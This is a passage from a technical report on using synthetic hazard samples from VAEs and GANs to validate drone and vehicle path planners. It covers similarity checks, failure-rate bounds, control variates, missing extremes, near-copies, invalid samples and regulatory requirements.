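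A generated sample that is moderately close to a real recording may be a copy or a blurred average, because an average is fairly close to every recording. Dividing the distance to the nearest recording by the distance to the second nearest distinguishes the two. The ratio is close to 0 for a copy and close to 1 for an average. This check does not detect a copy that the generator has shifted across the map, for the same reason that raw distances are unreliable for plumes.

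### Violations of known equations

Some metrics, such as the Hamiltonian errors in *Case Studies*, measure how far each sample violates the governing equations. Because they score each sample separately, they need no reference set, but they can't detect missing variety, as happened with the collapsed GANs. When the data contain disturbances, as in the noisy linear systems, real data violate the equations too, so synthetic data should match the real data's score.

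Averages of these indices can hide bad samples. For observed vehicles with λ = 2, the split VAE had a lower mean violation than the plain VAE, but its worst violation was 26.0, compared with 15.4 for the plain VAE. Bapat and colleagues also cite the split VAE's lower minimum as a sign of high-quality samples, but the best of 1,000 samples is weak evidence of the quality of the rest, and testers will use all of them.

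### Training on synthetic data and testing on real data

The last kind of measure is how useful the samples are, regardless of how they look. Engineers train a model on synthetic data, test it on real data, and compare its performance with that of a model trained on real data. Ballentine and colleagues did this for lander controllers, using a simulation in place of the real world.

Aly and Sharpanskykh used about 61,000 flights to and from New York State in January 2023 to compare a VAE for tables with a Gaussian copula, a statistical model that describes each column separately and then links the columns through correlations. The copula's records were statistically closer to the real ones. But the copula was too slow for large datasets, and the smaller synthetic sets it produced may underrepresent some flight patterns, which makes them less suitable for training. The VAE could learn from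 all the data and generate as many records as the researchers needed. Delay predictors trained on synthetic records were about as accurate as those trained on real ones.

The generator with the best similarity scores is not always the most useful, and data that is useful for training may not be useful for validation. A delay predictor or a lander controller can learn the ordinary cases well from samples without any extremes, and leaving out the extremes will hardly change its average error if most test cases are ordinary. The test also needs real data that the generator was not given, so the missing reference set is a problem here too.

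### Checks that work with tens of samples

With 25 recordings, the equation indices and the nearest-neighbour check for copying are still usable, and moments can reveal large errors in the variance. The MMD with a permutation test can still reject a bad generator. The Wasserstein distance on whole maps, the clipped scores and a trained classifier are too noisy at this sample size to base a decision on.

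The strength of the random disturbances is easier to estimate than the variety of whole hazards. If the team knows the matrix A, it can predict each map from the one before and subtract the prediction from the actual map to get the disturbance. Twenty-five recordings of four maps contain 75 such steps. For one bump whose disturbances are independent and equally strong at all times, the error on their variance is √(2/75), or 16 percent, instead of 29 percent. The same calculation on the synthetic samples shows whether the generator's disturbances are too weak.

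It also helps to reduce each sample to a few numbers that matter to the planner, such as the peak intensity at the pass or the number of hours below a safe level. The team can then compare the real and synthetic distributions of each number, which avoids the problem of measuring distances between maps. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test does this by finding the largest gap between the shares of real and synthetic samples that fall below the same value. With 25 recordings and a large synthetic set, it detects a difference only when that gap exceeds about 26 percentage points.

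The tail can also be checked roughly. If the generator is right, the share of its samples that exceed the highest of the 25 recorded peaks should average 1 in 26, and in 95 percent of cases should lie between 0.1 and 14 percent. If fewer than 1 in 1,000 synthetic fires exceed the recorded maximum, the tail is probably too thin. The check is lenient because the generator was trained on the recording that sets the maximum. The VAE in the five-fire example would usually pass, even though it generated a severe fire in 1.5 percent of samples when the true rate was 2.8 percent. Detecting that difference reliably would take more than 800 recordings.

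## What a test on synthetic samples can establish

The team draws a smoke sample from the generator, lets the planner route the drone through it, and scores the flight against limits fixed beforehand, such as a maximum exposure and a minimum battery charge on arrival. A flight that breaks any limit counts as a failure. After n samples, the number of failures divided by n estimates the planner's failure rate.

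The planner must get only the information it would have in flight, such as the latest map and the readings from the drone's own sensors, while the scoring program uses the whole sample. A planner that receives all four maps of a hazard at launch can steer around a flare-up before it happens. The team should also not test the planner on samples from the generator that supplied its training data, since even new samples from that generator have the same faults as the training data.

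None of the Worcester group's papers on generators reports such a test. In March 2025 Bapat and colleagues left path planning for future work, and Ballentine and colleagues used generated landings only for training.

In *3D Underwater Path Planning via Generative Flow Field Surrogates*, Cooper-Baldock, Santos and colleagues (2026) planned routes for a small underwater vehicle that must cross a larger vehicle's propeller wake to return to it. Simulating one wake takes hours on a computing cluster, so the team trained two GANs to generate wakes in under 150 microseconds. The planner searched for the lowest-energy route using a uniform current, the simulated wake or a generated wake, with 19,800 routes for each. The team then scored every route on the simulated wake. Routes planned with the simulated wake used 5.7 to 12.5 percent less energy than those planned with a uniform current. Routes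 planned with the generated wakes achieved about 45 to 60 percent of that saving, though the GANs had trained on the same set of 550 flow conditions used in the test and might do worse on new ones.

That study used the generated wakes as the planner's map, not as test conditions, but its timing results still matter for testing. The route search took 56 seconds on average with simulated wakes and 45 seconds with generated ones. The team attributes the difference to a smoother energy landscape. A speed test on generated wakes alone would have made the planner look about a fifth faster than with simulated ones.

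### Sampling error

Suppose a planner fails in none of n independent runs. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that gives the result at least a 5 percent chance is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n when n is large

The upper bound on the failure rate is 0.003 percent after 100,000 synthetic runs without a failure and 11 percent after 25 real runs without one. The synthetic bound is much smaller, but it applies only to samples from the generator.

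Engineers can reduce sampling error further with importance sampling, which draws dangerous conditions more often than they occur and gives each of those results a smaller weight to compensate. *Adaptive Testing for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes a simulated overtaking test in which estimating the accident rate to within 10 percent took 55,000 ordinary runs. Importance sampling reduced that to 385 runs, and a further statistical adjustment reduced it to 12.

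The same method works with a VAE because the distribution of its latent variables is known. Suppose the planner fails only when one latent variable exceeds 4. Under ordinary sampling, this happens about once in 31,600 samples. If the team doubles that variable's standard deviation, it happens about once in 44 samples, and each failure gets a weight of at most 0.005. The team can then estimate the failure rate precisely from far fewer runs, but the estimate is still for the generator's distribution.

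### Generator error

More runs do not reduce the generator's own error. In the lander data of Ballentine and colleagues, 1,000 real landings ended an average of 4.6 from the target state, with a standard deviation of 2.0. Landings generated by the mutual-information VAE, which was trained on 25 real ones, averaged 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.8. With 1,000 generated landings, the sampling error on the average is about 0.05, yet the average is 0.8 too low. A million would reduce the sampling error to 0.0016, but the average would still be about 0.8 too low.

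Aref, Shortle and Sherry (2023) ran into a similar difficulty in *Using AI to Generate Synthetic Flight Tracks for Collision Risk Analysis*. They trained a VAE on arrivals at Zurich Airport and generated 100,000 tracks from a single seed track. The synthetic tracks matched the recorded ones on some measures but not all. They left open whether the tails match, and whether it is possible to calculate how many synthetic tracks a given number of recorded ones can support. Both questions need answers before the tracks can support an estimate of collision risk.

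A short derivation shows how large the generator's error can be. Let p(x) be the real probability of condition x, q(x) its probability under the generator, and F the set of conditions in which the planner fails. Then

P_generator(failure) − P_real(failure) = Σ [q(x) − p(x)], summed over F

This difference is largest if F contains every condition that the generator produces too often and no others. The total excess over those conditions is the total variation distance:

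TV = ½ Σ |q(x) − p(x)|, summed over all conditions

The factor of ½ is there because both distributions add up to 1, so the total excess equals the total shortfall. If F instead contains only the conditions that the generator produces too rarely, the difference is −TV. Therefore

|P_generator(failure) − P_real(failure)| ≤ TV

For continuous quantities such as smoke intensity, integrals replace the sums. The bound also holds for a planner that makes random choices, if each condition is weighted by its probability of causing a failure.

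Suppose the smoke at the pass falls into three classes:

| Smoke | Real share | Generator's share |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 90% | 91% |
| Moderate | 8% | 8% |
| Thick | 2% | 1% |

The distance is ½ × (0.01 + 0 + 0.01) = 0.01. A planner that fails only in moderate smoke has a failure rate of 8 percent in both columns, so the generator causes no error. A planner that fails only in thick smoke has a real failure rate of 2 percent but fails in 1 percent of the synthetic runs, an error of 1 percentage point, which is the largest the bound allows. Safety tests tend to resemble the second case, because planners usually fail in severe conditions and generators often produce too few of those conditions.

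The next table adds the distance of 0.01 to the sampling bound.

| Synthetic runs without a failure | Bound on the generator's failure rate | Bound on the real failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1.003% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 1.0003% |

After a few thousand runs, further runs add almost nothing. A bound of 1 percent on the failure rate would still be valuable, since it would take about 300 real flights without a failure to establish the same bound.

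### What 25 recordings can prove about the distance

It is hard to show that the distance is 0.01. Suppose a generator is correct except that it never produces one kind of hazard, which occurs on 11 percent of days. The distance is then 0.11. There is about a 5 percent chance that none of the 25 recordings contains this hazard, in which case no comparison with the recordings could reveal the omission. If the hazard occurs on 5 percent of days, the chance that all 25 miss it is 28 percent.

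Recordings alone therefore cannot establish a distance much below 0.11 with 95 percent confidence. The team gets the same limit without a generator by replaying the 25 recordings and finding no failures. Any stronger claim needs other information, such as a known equation or records from other valleys, and is only as reliable as that information.

Reducing each sample to the numbers that affect the planner also helps with this bound. If a failure depends only on the peak intensity at the pass, the team needs only the distance for that number, which is never larger than the distance for whole maps.

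A limit on ratios is even more useful. If no condition is more than c times as common in reality as in the generator's output, the real failure rate is at most c times the failure rate on that output. In the table of smoke classes, c is 2, because thick smoke is twice as common in reality. After 100,000 runs without a failure, the real rate would be at most 0.006 percent, rather than 1.003 percent. Thick smoke would appear in about 1,000 of those runs, so a planner that could not handle it would fail many times. Generating a hazard too rarely therefore weakens the test only to a limited degree, but omitting it entirely makes c infinite, so the test gives no bound.

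Frequencies matter more when the planner sometimes fails. If it fails in 0.1 percent of light, 1 percent of moderate and 20 percent of thick smoke, its real failure rate is 0.57 percent, but the test would give 0.37 percent. Mammen, Kayatas and Wagner, in *Guided Latent Spaces for Controllable Multi-Scenario Generation in Autonomous Driving*, warn that even small errors in how often scenarios occur make such estimates unreliable. They trained a VAE on about 44,600 highway manoeuvres of six types and reserved one latent variable for the type, so that engineers can choose which type to generate.

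A generator with this kind of control lets a team test each type separately and weight the results by the recorded frequencies. In the smoke example, this would give the correct 0.57 percent. But the team would need to know that thick smoke occurs 2 percent of the time, and 25 recordings would probably contain no example of it.

### Correcting simulated runs with a few real ones

Real flights can correct simulated ones if the team simulates each real flight too. It flies n missions, records the conditions and replays them in the simulator. It then simulates k further missions that nobody flew. Let Fᵢ be the result of a real flight, Gᵢ the simulated result in the same conditions, and G′ⱼ the result of an extra simulation. The estimate of the average real result is

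μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (1/k) Σ βG′ⱼ

This is the method of control variates, and β is a weight the team chooses. When β = 1, the estimator is the basic one used in prediction-powered inference, which adds the simulator's average error to the average simulated result.

Suppose 25 real flights have an average exposure of 52, and the simulator gives an average of 47 for the same conditions. A thousand further simulations average 49. With β = 1, the estimate is 49 + (52 − 47) = 54. This is higher than both the real and the simulated averages because the simulated exposure is 5 too low on average and the 25 flights took place in milder conditions than usual.

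Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derived the variance of the estimate with the best choice of β:

Var(μ̂) = (1/n) × (1 − ρ²k/(k + n)) × Var(F)

Here ρ is the correlation between real and simulated results. Averaging the real flights alone gives a variance of Var(F)/n, so the middle factor is the gain from adding simulations. The table applies the formula to 25 real flights and 1,000 extra simulations.

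| Correlation | Real flights needed for the same precision without simulation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 33 |
| 0.9 | 119 |
| 0.99 | 571 |

Luo and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, tested the method on recorded drives. They estimated the average distance to the nearest vehicle at intersections from 138 real drives with matching simulations and 781 extra simulations. The estimate was as precise as one from 807 real drives. Real and simulated values had a correlation of 0.995, partly because the simulator reconstructed scenes that the car had already driven through under the same driving policy. A planner that chooses a very different route would be harder to predict.

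The method helped very little for a four-legged robot, where the correlation was 0.07. The team then used 50 of its 200 real trials to train a small network to predict the real result from the simulated result and the commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but the variance fell by only 6 percent because those 50 trials were no longer available for the estimate.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects. The team used 60 real evaluations, each paired with a simulated one, and up to 700 further simulations. The correlation between real and simulated scores was 0.72, and the confidence interval for the average score shrank from 0.187 to 0.16. By the team's measure, getting the narrower interval without simulation would have taken over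 25 percent more real evaluations. For a second controller, the correlation was 0.59 and the saving was over 20 percent. When the team left out that controller's hardest starting position, both the correlation and the benefit fell to about zero.

Extra simulations stopped helping early in these experiments because the simulator's average error was estimated only from the 60 pairs. Running more simulations could not make that estimate more certain.

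Badithela and colleagues point out that control variates can also give too narrow a confidence interval when there are few pairs, because the variance estimated from those pairs can be too low. The problem is worst in pass-or-fail tests. If all 25 real flights and their simulations succeed, every difference is zero and so is the estimated variance, although the true failure rate could still be 11 percent. The intervals that Badithela and colleagues propose avoid this error because they hold for any number of trials, provided the scores lie in a known range. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), a benchmark for robot manipulation, uses a version of the same approach.

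These guarantees all assume that the extra conditions come from the same distribution as the real ones. Samples from a VAE or a VRNN break that assumption. The average value of the estimate then becomes

E[μ̂] = E_real[F] + β(E_generator[G] − E_real[G])

The real flights correct the simulator's errors in what happens in a given condition, but not the generator's errors in how often each condition occurs, which remain in the second term. If the team estimates that term from its 25 recorded conditions and subtracts it, the synthetic runs cancel out and only the average of the 25 real flights is left.

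Recordings made when nobody was flying are a better source of extra conditions. Weather archives, or fires filmed from the ground, may supply hundreds of conditions for the price of a sensor. The selection still has to be fair. Luo and colleagues warn that test data often over-represent interesting or dangerous situations, and that their method estimates averages, not the rare worst outcomes.

*Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) uses simulators to predict, before each real trial, whether its score will be above or below the running average, and gives the trial more weight when the prediction is more confident. The weighted average is more accurate than a plain one only if the weights reduce variance by more than the bias they introduce. Mahboob and colleagues argue that a simulator can be wrong about the scores and still be useful if it predicts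 their direction. A flawed hazard generator might be useful in this way, but the method still needs real trials.

### Tests that do not need accurate frequencies

Synthetic samples are well suited to finding failures. If a planner flies a vehicle into thick smoke in one synthetic sample, engineers can check whether the sample obeys the known equations, replay it in another simulator, and try to stage something similar on a test range. A failure that recurs on the range is a real fault, however often the generator produces those conditions. Engineers can therefore search for hard samples without keeping to the generator's distribution, though they will spend some time on false alarms.

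Comparing two planners also requires less of the generator, particularly if both run on the same samples. Suppose planner A fails on 30 of 1,000 samples and planner B on 20, and both fail on 18 of the same samples. That leaves 14 samples on which only one planner failed, and A failed on 12 of them. If the planners were equally likely to fail, a split at least this uneven would occur about 1.3 percent of the time. If they had run on different samples, a gap of 10 or more failures would occur about 16 percent of the time.

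Comparing two planners on synthetic samples is safest when one fails in every condition where the other fails, and in some others too. The other planner is then at least as good, however often each condition occurs. If the planners have different weaknesses, their ranking on synthetic samples can differ from their ranking in reality. For example, planner A might fail only in thick smoke, which makes up 2 percent of real conditions but 1 percent of synthetic ones, while planner B fails only in strong gusts, which make up 1.5 percent of both. A would then fail less often than B on synthetic samples but more often in reality.

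*Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learned models for robots, describes attempts to check such rankings. One study compared a video generator's predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a controller. Another reported correlations across only four controllers. With so few, a correlation must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant. The survey concludes that the agreement covers only the controllers and measures tested, not individual runs or new types of controller.

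Third, engineers can use synthetic samples to test a planner in conditions worse than any on record. In the one-bump example, the equation predicted a height of 4.39 after three hours, and a flare-up added 1.61. Suppose that was the largest flare-up on record, and that the planner stays within its limits while the intensity at the centre is below 8. The intensity there is 1 + 4.39 plus the flare-up, so the planner fails once the flare-up reaches 2.61, about 1.6 times the largest recorded. Engineers can report this margin without knowing how often such flare-ups occur.

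The severe samples must still be physically possible. A VAE decoder trained on 25 recordings has not been trained on conditions beyond them, so it is safer to generate these samples from a known equation with stronger disturbances than from extreme latent variables. Someone who knows the valley must then judge whether a margin of 1.6 is enough.

### Regulators' demands on virtual tests

UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, allows simulation in the safety assessment, especially for scenarios that are hard to stage on a track or a road. The manufacturer has to show what the simulation tool covers, that it is valid for the scenario in question, and how well its results correlate with physical tests. Simulation cannot replace the physical tests that the regulation prescribes.

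The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles. As adopted in 2022, it requires an assessment of a virtual test system's capability, accuracy, correctness, usability and fitness for purpose, and the manufacturer must characterise the uncertainty in the input data and the model. A hazard generator would be part of such a system, so the manufacturer would have to estimate the generator's error, and a large number of failure-free runs would not be enough.

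The same regulation mentions one death per ten million hours of operation as an indicative target. If each test run lasted an hour, proving that a vehicle meets this target through the total variation bound would require a distance below 0.0000001. Comparing synthetic samples with tens or even thousands of recordings cannot establish a distance that small.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, in its 2024 guidance on machine learning, asks applicants to show that their datasets are complete and representative of the conditions in which the system will operate. Synthetic samples can fill gaps that engineers know about, such as a wind direction with few recordings. To show that the resulting dataset is representative, the applicant still needs evidence of how often those conditions occur.

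## Where synthetic samples mislead a validation

A synthetic test makes the vehicle look safer than it is if the generator leaves out hazards the planner can't handle, and less safe if it produces hazards that could never occur. Overestimating safety is more dangerous, because engineers investigate failures but rarely passes. The total variation bound limits the size of both errors, but engineers can't use it to determine their direction or cause.

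### Extremes that never appear

A hazard that occurs on 1 percent of days has a 78 percent chance (0.99²⁵) of not appearing in 25 recordings made on randomly chosen days. A team would need 299 such recordings for a 95 percent chance of including it at least once. A generator trained without an example of the hazard will probably never produce it, so a planner that fails only when the hazard is present would pass every synthetic test.

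More data does not always help. One version of the VAE that Aly and Sharpanskykh trained on tens of thousands of airline records generated no delayed departures, though the real records contained them. They suspect posterior collapse. The delays reappeared when they trained on a larger set of inputs that included the actual departure time.

There is also a mathematical limit on the extremes that a decoder can generate. The common layers of a neural network have a maximum slope, so moving the latent vector by one unit changes the output by at most some constant L. Normally distributed latent variables are rarely far from zero, so the output is rarely far from its average. Tam and Dunson (2025), in *On the Statistical Capacity of Deep Generative Models*, express this as a bound:

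Pr(|u · (f(z) − E[f(z)])| ≥ t) ≤ 2 exp(−t² / (C²pL²))

Here f(z) is a generated sample with p values, u is any vector of length 1 in the sample space, and C is a fixed constant. The latent variables follow a standard normal distribution. For a single quantity, such as the peak intensity of a fire, a classical version of the bound is 2 exp(−t²/2L²).

Suppose L is 2 for the peak intensity. The table compares the bound with a heavy-tailed hazard, whose extremes follow a power law. Here, doubling the excess over the average divides its probability by eight.

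| Excess over the average peak | Highest possible share of generated fires | Share of heavy-tailed fires |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 | 0.00075% | 1.1% |
| 20 | below 10⁻¹⁸% | 0.14% |

Tam and Dunson note that neither more training data nor a larger network removes this limit. A network with a steeper slope can imitate a heavy tail further out, so the limit matters most for events far beyond the record. For diffusion models, L is the product of the slopes of all the steps, which can make the bound very loose.

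In their experiments, however, several GANs and a diffusion model trained on 10,000 values from a very heavy-tailed distribution matched its centre but generated no outliers, and a VAE's training never converged. A GAN trained on 4,096 days of stock returns reproduced how two market indices move together, but the returns it generated were much too concentrated around the average.

Bounded latent variables limit the range of outputs more strictly. Bapat and colleagues gave their wind GANs 20 latent variables drawn uniformly between −1 and 1. Two such vectors are at most about 8.9 apart, so no quantity in the output can vary by more than about 8.9L, where L is the generator's Lipschitz constant. *Pareto GAN* (2021) describes a GAN with uniform noise that was trained on heavy-tailed data but generated only values between −15 and 15.

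Several groups have responded by building heavy tails into the generator. In *A VAE Approach to Sample Multivariate Extremes*, Lafon, Naveau and Fablet (2023) split each sample into a radius, its overall size, and an angle, the share at each place. In a river network, the radius would be the total flow and the angle its division among the rivers. One VAE generates the radius from a heavy-tailed latent variable, and another generates an angle for that radius.

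Lafon and colleagues prove that simply feeding heavy-tailed noise to an ordinary network makes the largest samples line up along a few fixed directions, at most one per latent variable. A generator with 16 latent variables would therefore have at most 16 patterns for its worst storms.

One team compared its VAE with a standard VAE on samples of five numbers, using only 250 for training. The team's VAE had a loss for the radius of 0.88 on the training samples and 1.12 on 10,000 new ones. The standard VAE's loss rose from 1.21 to infinity because it gave some of the new samples practically no probability. The team also had another 750 samples for monitoring the training, and a flight campaign would not supply these extra samples.

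Heavy-tailed noise also helps with weather data. *Adapting Noise to Data* (2025) describes generators trained on 100,000 small weather maps. The error in the tail of the rainfall distribution was 0.207 with normal noise, and 0.101 and 0.039 with two heavy-tailed alternatives. *Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) reports that its method also did better on weather fields than a version with normal noise. But *Fine-Tuning Generative Models for Extreme Events via CVaR-Penalized Wasserstein Gradient Flows* (2026) notes that generators designed for heavy tails still capture them inadequately in practice.

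Cherkaoui, Halconruy and Ocello (2026), in *Radial Tail Repair*, leave the trained generator alone and stretch its extreme samples. They choose a size u above which a sample's size and pattern are roughly independent. They then fit a power law to the real sizes above u and another to the generated ones, and enlarge the generated samples until the tails agree:

new size = u (π_real / π_gen)^(1/α_real) (r/u)^(α_gen/α_real)

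Here r is the old size, π is the share of samples above the threshold u, and α is the exponent of the power law. Suppose u is 10, 10 percent of real samples lie above it with an exponent of 3, and 5 percent of generated samples lie above it with an exponent of 4. The method then enlarges a generated fire of size 20 to 31.7. Cherkaoui and colleagues report that it substantially improved coverage of extremes on weather and wildfire data.

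Stretching a sample does not change its pattern, so if the generator puts the worst smoke on the wrong slope, the stretched samples will too. The method also needs real extreme recordings to estimate the exponent. Of 25 recordings, typically only two or three would exceed a threshold that 10 percent of samples exceed, which leaves an error of about 60 percent on the exponent. If the team estimated an exponent of 2 instead of 3, the method would stretch the fire of size 20 to 57, and the planner would look less safe than it is.

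A long record of a single number, such as the daily peak reading at a nearby smoke sensor, is a better source for the exponent. But the sensor may not be at the pass, so the team has to assume that both places have the same kind of tail.

### Equations shared by the generator and the planner

A planner often forecasts a hazard using the same equations that produced the generator's simulated samples. A test on those samples can't expose an error in the equations, because the planner's forecasts and the test conditions are wrong in the same way.

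Suppose both use the height equation with a decay of 0.2 per hour, while smoke in the valley thins at 0.1 per hour. After three hours, a bump that starts at a height of 8 is 5.93 high in the valley instead of the predicted 4.39, and the intensity at its centre is 6.93 instead of 5.39. A planner with a limit of 6 sends the drone through the centre, so the drone passes the synthetic test but breaks the limit in the valley. If the equations overstate the hazard instead, the drone takes needless detours, and engineers have no reason from the test results to question them.

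If the private variables don't separate real samples from simulated ones, the recordings shift the generator's output part of the way towards reality. An equal mixture gives an intensity of 6.16 at the centre, just high enough to reveal the problem. With 25 recordings and 1,000 simulations, the average drops to 5.43 and the planner passes.

The threat-field experiments could not reveal this fault, because Bapat and colleagues generated both the "real" and the simulated hazards with the same equations. Their least-exposure experiments did include a simulator with the wrong λ.

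The step-by-step predictions used to measure the random disturbances also reveal a constant error in the equation, because the differences between the real heights and the predictions then don't average zero. In the example, the real heights would be 0.63 higher on average. If the random disturbances have a standard deviation of 0.5, the average difference over the 75 steps in 25 recordings has a standard error of 0.06, so the discrepancy would be obvious.

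This check can't detect an equation that fails only in conditions the team hasn't recorded, such as a layer of warm air trapping smoke in the valley for a day. The check is also weak if the team has already tuned the equation to the same recordings. A simulator built on different physics is a better test in these cases, but the two simulators can still share a simplification.

### Near-copies that inflate the test

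Suppose a generator has memorised the 25 hazard recordings it was trained on and produces 400 slight variations of each. If a planner passes all 10,000 runs, its failure rate would appear to be below 0.03 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But the runs cover only 25 distinct hazards, so the upper bound at that confidence is really about 11 percent.

The statistics of surveys that sample whole households instead of individuals give a formula for this loss. If each recording has m variations and there are n samples in total, the number of independent runs they are worth is

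n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between the planner's scores on two variations of the same recording. For 10,000 samples from 25 recordings, the results are:

| Correlation between variations | Equivalent number of independent runs |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 244 |
| 0.01 | 2,004 |

The correlation is between scores, not between maps. The drone can take the same route with the same exposure on two maps that look different, and the second run then adds almost no information.

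Near-copies usually make a vehicle look safer than the evidence warrants, but they can also make it look less safe. Suppose one of the 25 recordings captured a freak event that defeats the planner. Its 400 variations produce a failure rate of 4 percent that appears accurate to within 0.4 percentage points, but one failure in 25 recordings is compatible with any rate from 0.1 to 20 percent.

To estimate ρ, a team can group the synthetic samples by nearest recording and compare the variance in exposure between groups with the variance within them. If the variance is 9 between groups and 1 within them, ρ is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Exposure works better than a pass-or-fail score, which doesn't vary when every run passes.

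The team can also repeat the whole procedure a few hundred times. Each time, it draws 25 recordings at random from its original 25, allowing repeats, then trains a new generator, generates samples and tests the planner. The spread of the failure rates shows how much the result depends on which hazards the team happened to record. A small VAE trains quickly enough to make this practical. If no repetition produces a failure, the spread is zero, but the 11 percent bound still applies.

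### Samples that could not occur

A threat field can't be negative, but an ordinary decoder can output negative values. If the intensity in one corner of a generated map is −3 and λ is 1, each minute spent there lowers the planner's total by 2. The best plan is then to circle there forever. The test records a failure to arrive, although the planner worked as its designers intended.

If a share s of the samples is invalid and the planner fails on a share g of those, the measured failure rate is

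(1 − s)p + sg

where p is the failure rate on valid samples. With p = 1 percent, s = 14 percent and g = 30 percent, the result is 5.1 percent, five times the true rate.

Invalid samples can be common. Aly and Sharpanskykh discarded every synthetic flight whose route did not exist in the historical data. This removed between 14 and 59 percent of the 60,000 records from their VAE, depending on which inputs they used and how they encoded the times, and about half of the 5,000 records from their Gaussian copula. Some of the discarded routes may be plausible, and the researchers plan to examine them. The filter missed other errors, including flight times out of proportion to the distance. These rates are for airline records and may not apply to hazard maps, which can contain different errors.

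Filters seldom remove every bad image, and 6 percent of the images that passed the validator of Baresi and colleagues were bad. If a driving system failed on all of those, a true failure rate of 1 percent would appear as about 7 percent.

Faults in generated driving scenarios are harder to define. The survey *Generative AI for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) reports that generators often fail to capture cause and effect before a crash, such as a car braking because a pedestrian is crossing. Each vehicle's movement may be possible on its own while the combination makes no sense.

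Searching for failures makes the problem worse. *Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* warns that adversarial optimization, which adjusts a scenario until the vehicle fails, often produces unrealistic behaviour. Simply picking out the failures from a set of samples also concentrates the invalid ones. If 1 percent of samples are invalid and always cause a failure, and 0.1 percent of the valid ones cause a failure, then 91 percent of the failures come from invalid samples.

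Strict filters can also mislead a validation. Aly and Sharpanskykh describe a standard validity check that requires every continuous value to lie within the range of the real data. For a hazard generator, this rule would delete every fire more severe than the worst of the 25 recordings. It would remove the false failures but also the most useful samples, making the planner look safer than it is. A filter should therefore use physical limits, such as positive intensity, instead of the recorded range.

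The team can also run the filter on real recordings. If it accepts all 25 recordings, its true rejection rate for real hazards could still be as high as 11 percent, and severe hazards may make up most of those it rejects. Engineers should examine some of the passes as well as the failures, because a sample with impossibly thin smoke produces a false pass.

### Conditions that change after the recordings

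A generator trained on old recordings reproduces the conditions of the period when they were made, and those conditions can change. Suppose the peaks of the valley's fires have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.1, as in the earlier example. If drier summers raise the mean to 6, the share of fires that peak at 9 or more grows from 2.8 to 7.6 percent. The generator still produces the old share, so the planner looks safer than it is. If conditions become milder, the planner looks less safe than it is.

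Twenty-five new recordings are too few to detect the change reliably. The difference between two averages of 25 fires has a standard error of 0.59, so a standard test would detect a shift of 1 only about 40% of the time.

Learned weather models have been tested directly on conditions stronger than those in their training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Weather Models Predict Out-of-Distribution Gray Swan Tropical Cyclones?*, trained versions of the weather model FourCastNet with and without category 3 to 5 cyclones. All versions forecast ordinary global weather about equally well, so their average scores did not reveal that the version trained without any of these cyclones could not accurately forecast category 5 storms.

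The researchers also trained a version with strong cyclones removed from the data for only one ocean basin. It had some skill at forecasting them there, apparently because it had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For the drone, this suggests adding recordings of severe fires from other valleys, if the smoke behaves similarly there.

A team can run a small version of this experiment by removing the five most severe of its 25 recordings, training the generator on the other 20, and checking whether it ever produces a fire as severe as those five. If it doesn't, the team has little reason to trust the full generator beyond the conditions in its recordings. Success is weaker evidence, because next year's conditions may differ in ways other than severity.

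Robots also encounter places unlike those they trained in. In *Learning Real-world Autonomous Navigation by Self-Supervised Environment Synthesis*, Xu, Nair and colleagues (2022) started with a controller trained on 300 randomly generated obstacle maps. In detailed simulations of houses, which contained obstacle shapes that the random maps lacked, the controller reached its goal in 71.9 percent of runs.

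The team then made 5,000 runs in 50 simulated houses, picked out the 3,769 most difficult scenes, and trained a GAN on them. After further training on 100 maps from the GAN, the controller succeeded in 85.0 percent of runs in five other houses. Engineers could update a hazard generator in the same way with recordings made in service, but those recordings exist only once the vehicle is flying, so they can't support the decision to let it fly.

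### One generator for training and testing

Suppose real gusts have a standard deviation of 2, but a generator produces gusts with a standard deviation of 1.2. A planner trained on the generator's samples keeps a safety margin of 2.4, because only 2.3 percent of the generated gusts exceed it. In reality, 11.5 percent of gusts exceed that margin. A test on new samples from the same generator would still give 2.3 percent, because those samples also understate the gusts.

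In *Integrating Simulation and Machine Learning for Autonomous Aerial Combat Agents*, Dantas, Maximo and Yoneyama (2026) measured how synthetic samples affect training when recordings are scarce. A Brazilian Air Force pilot flew an attack manoeuvre 30 times in an F-16 simulator, and the team trained networks to predict the pilot's commands. They used a VAE to generate up to 150 extra flights, which they smoothed and experts reviewed.

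Some networks received only the seven quantities that instruments measure directly, such as altitude and distance to the target. Others also received nine derived quantities, such as speeds and accelerations. The table gives the share of the variation in the pilot's commands that each network explained, where 1 is perfect.

| Network | Inputs | No synthetic flights | 150 synthetic flights |
|---|---|---|---|
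| Without memory | 7 | 0.323 | 0.439 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 7 | 0.672 | 0.681 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 7 | 0.670 | 0.681 |
| Without memory | 16 | 0.726 | 0.397 |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 16 | 0.970 | 0.939 |
| Recurrent (GRU) | 16 | 0.971 | 0.937 |

The weakest network gained the most, reaching 0.455 with 60 synthetic flights, although its average error in the commands rose slightly. When the networks had all 16 inputs, each added batch of synthetic flights made every network worse. Dantas and colleagues conclude that when no real information is missing, extra samples only add a mismatch between the synthetic and real distributions.

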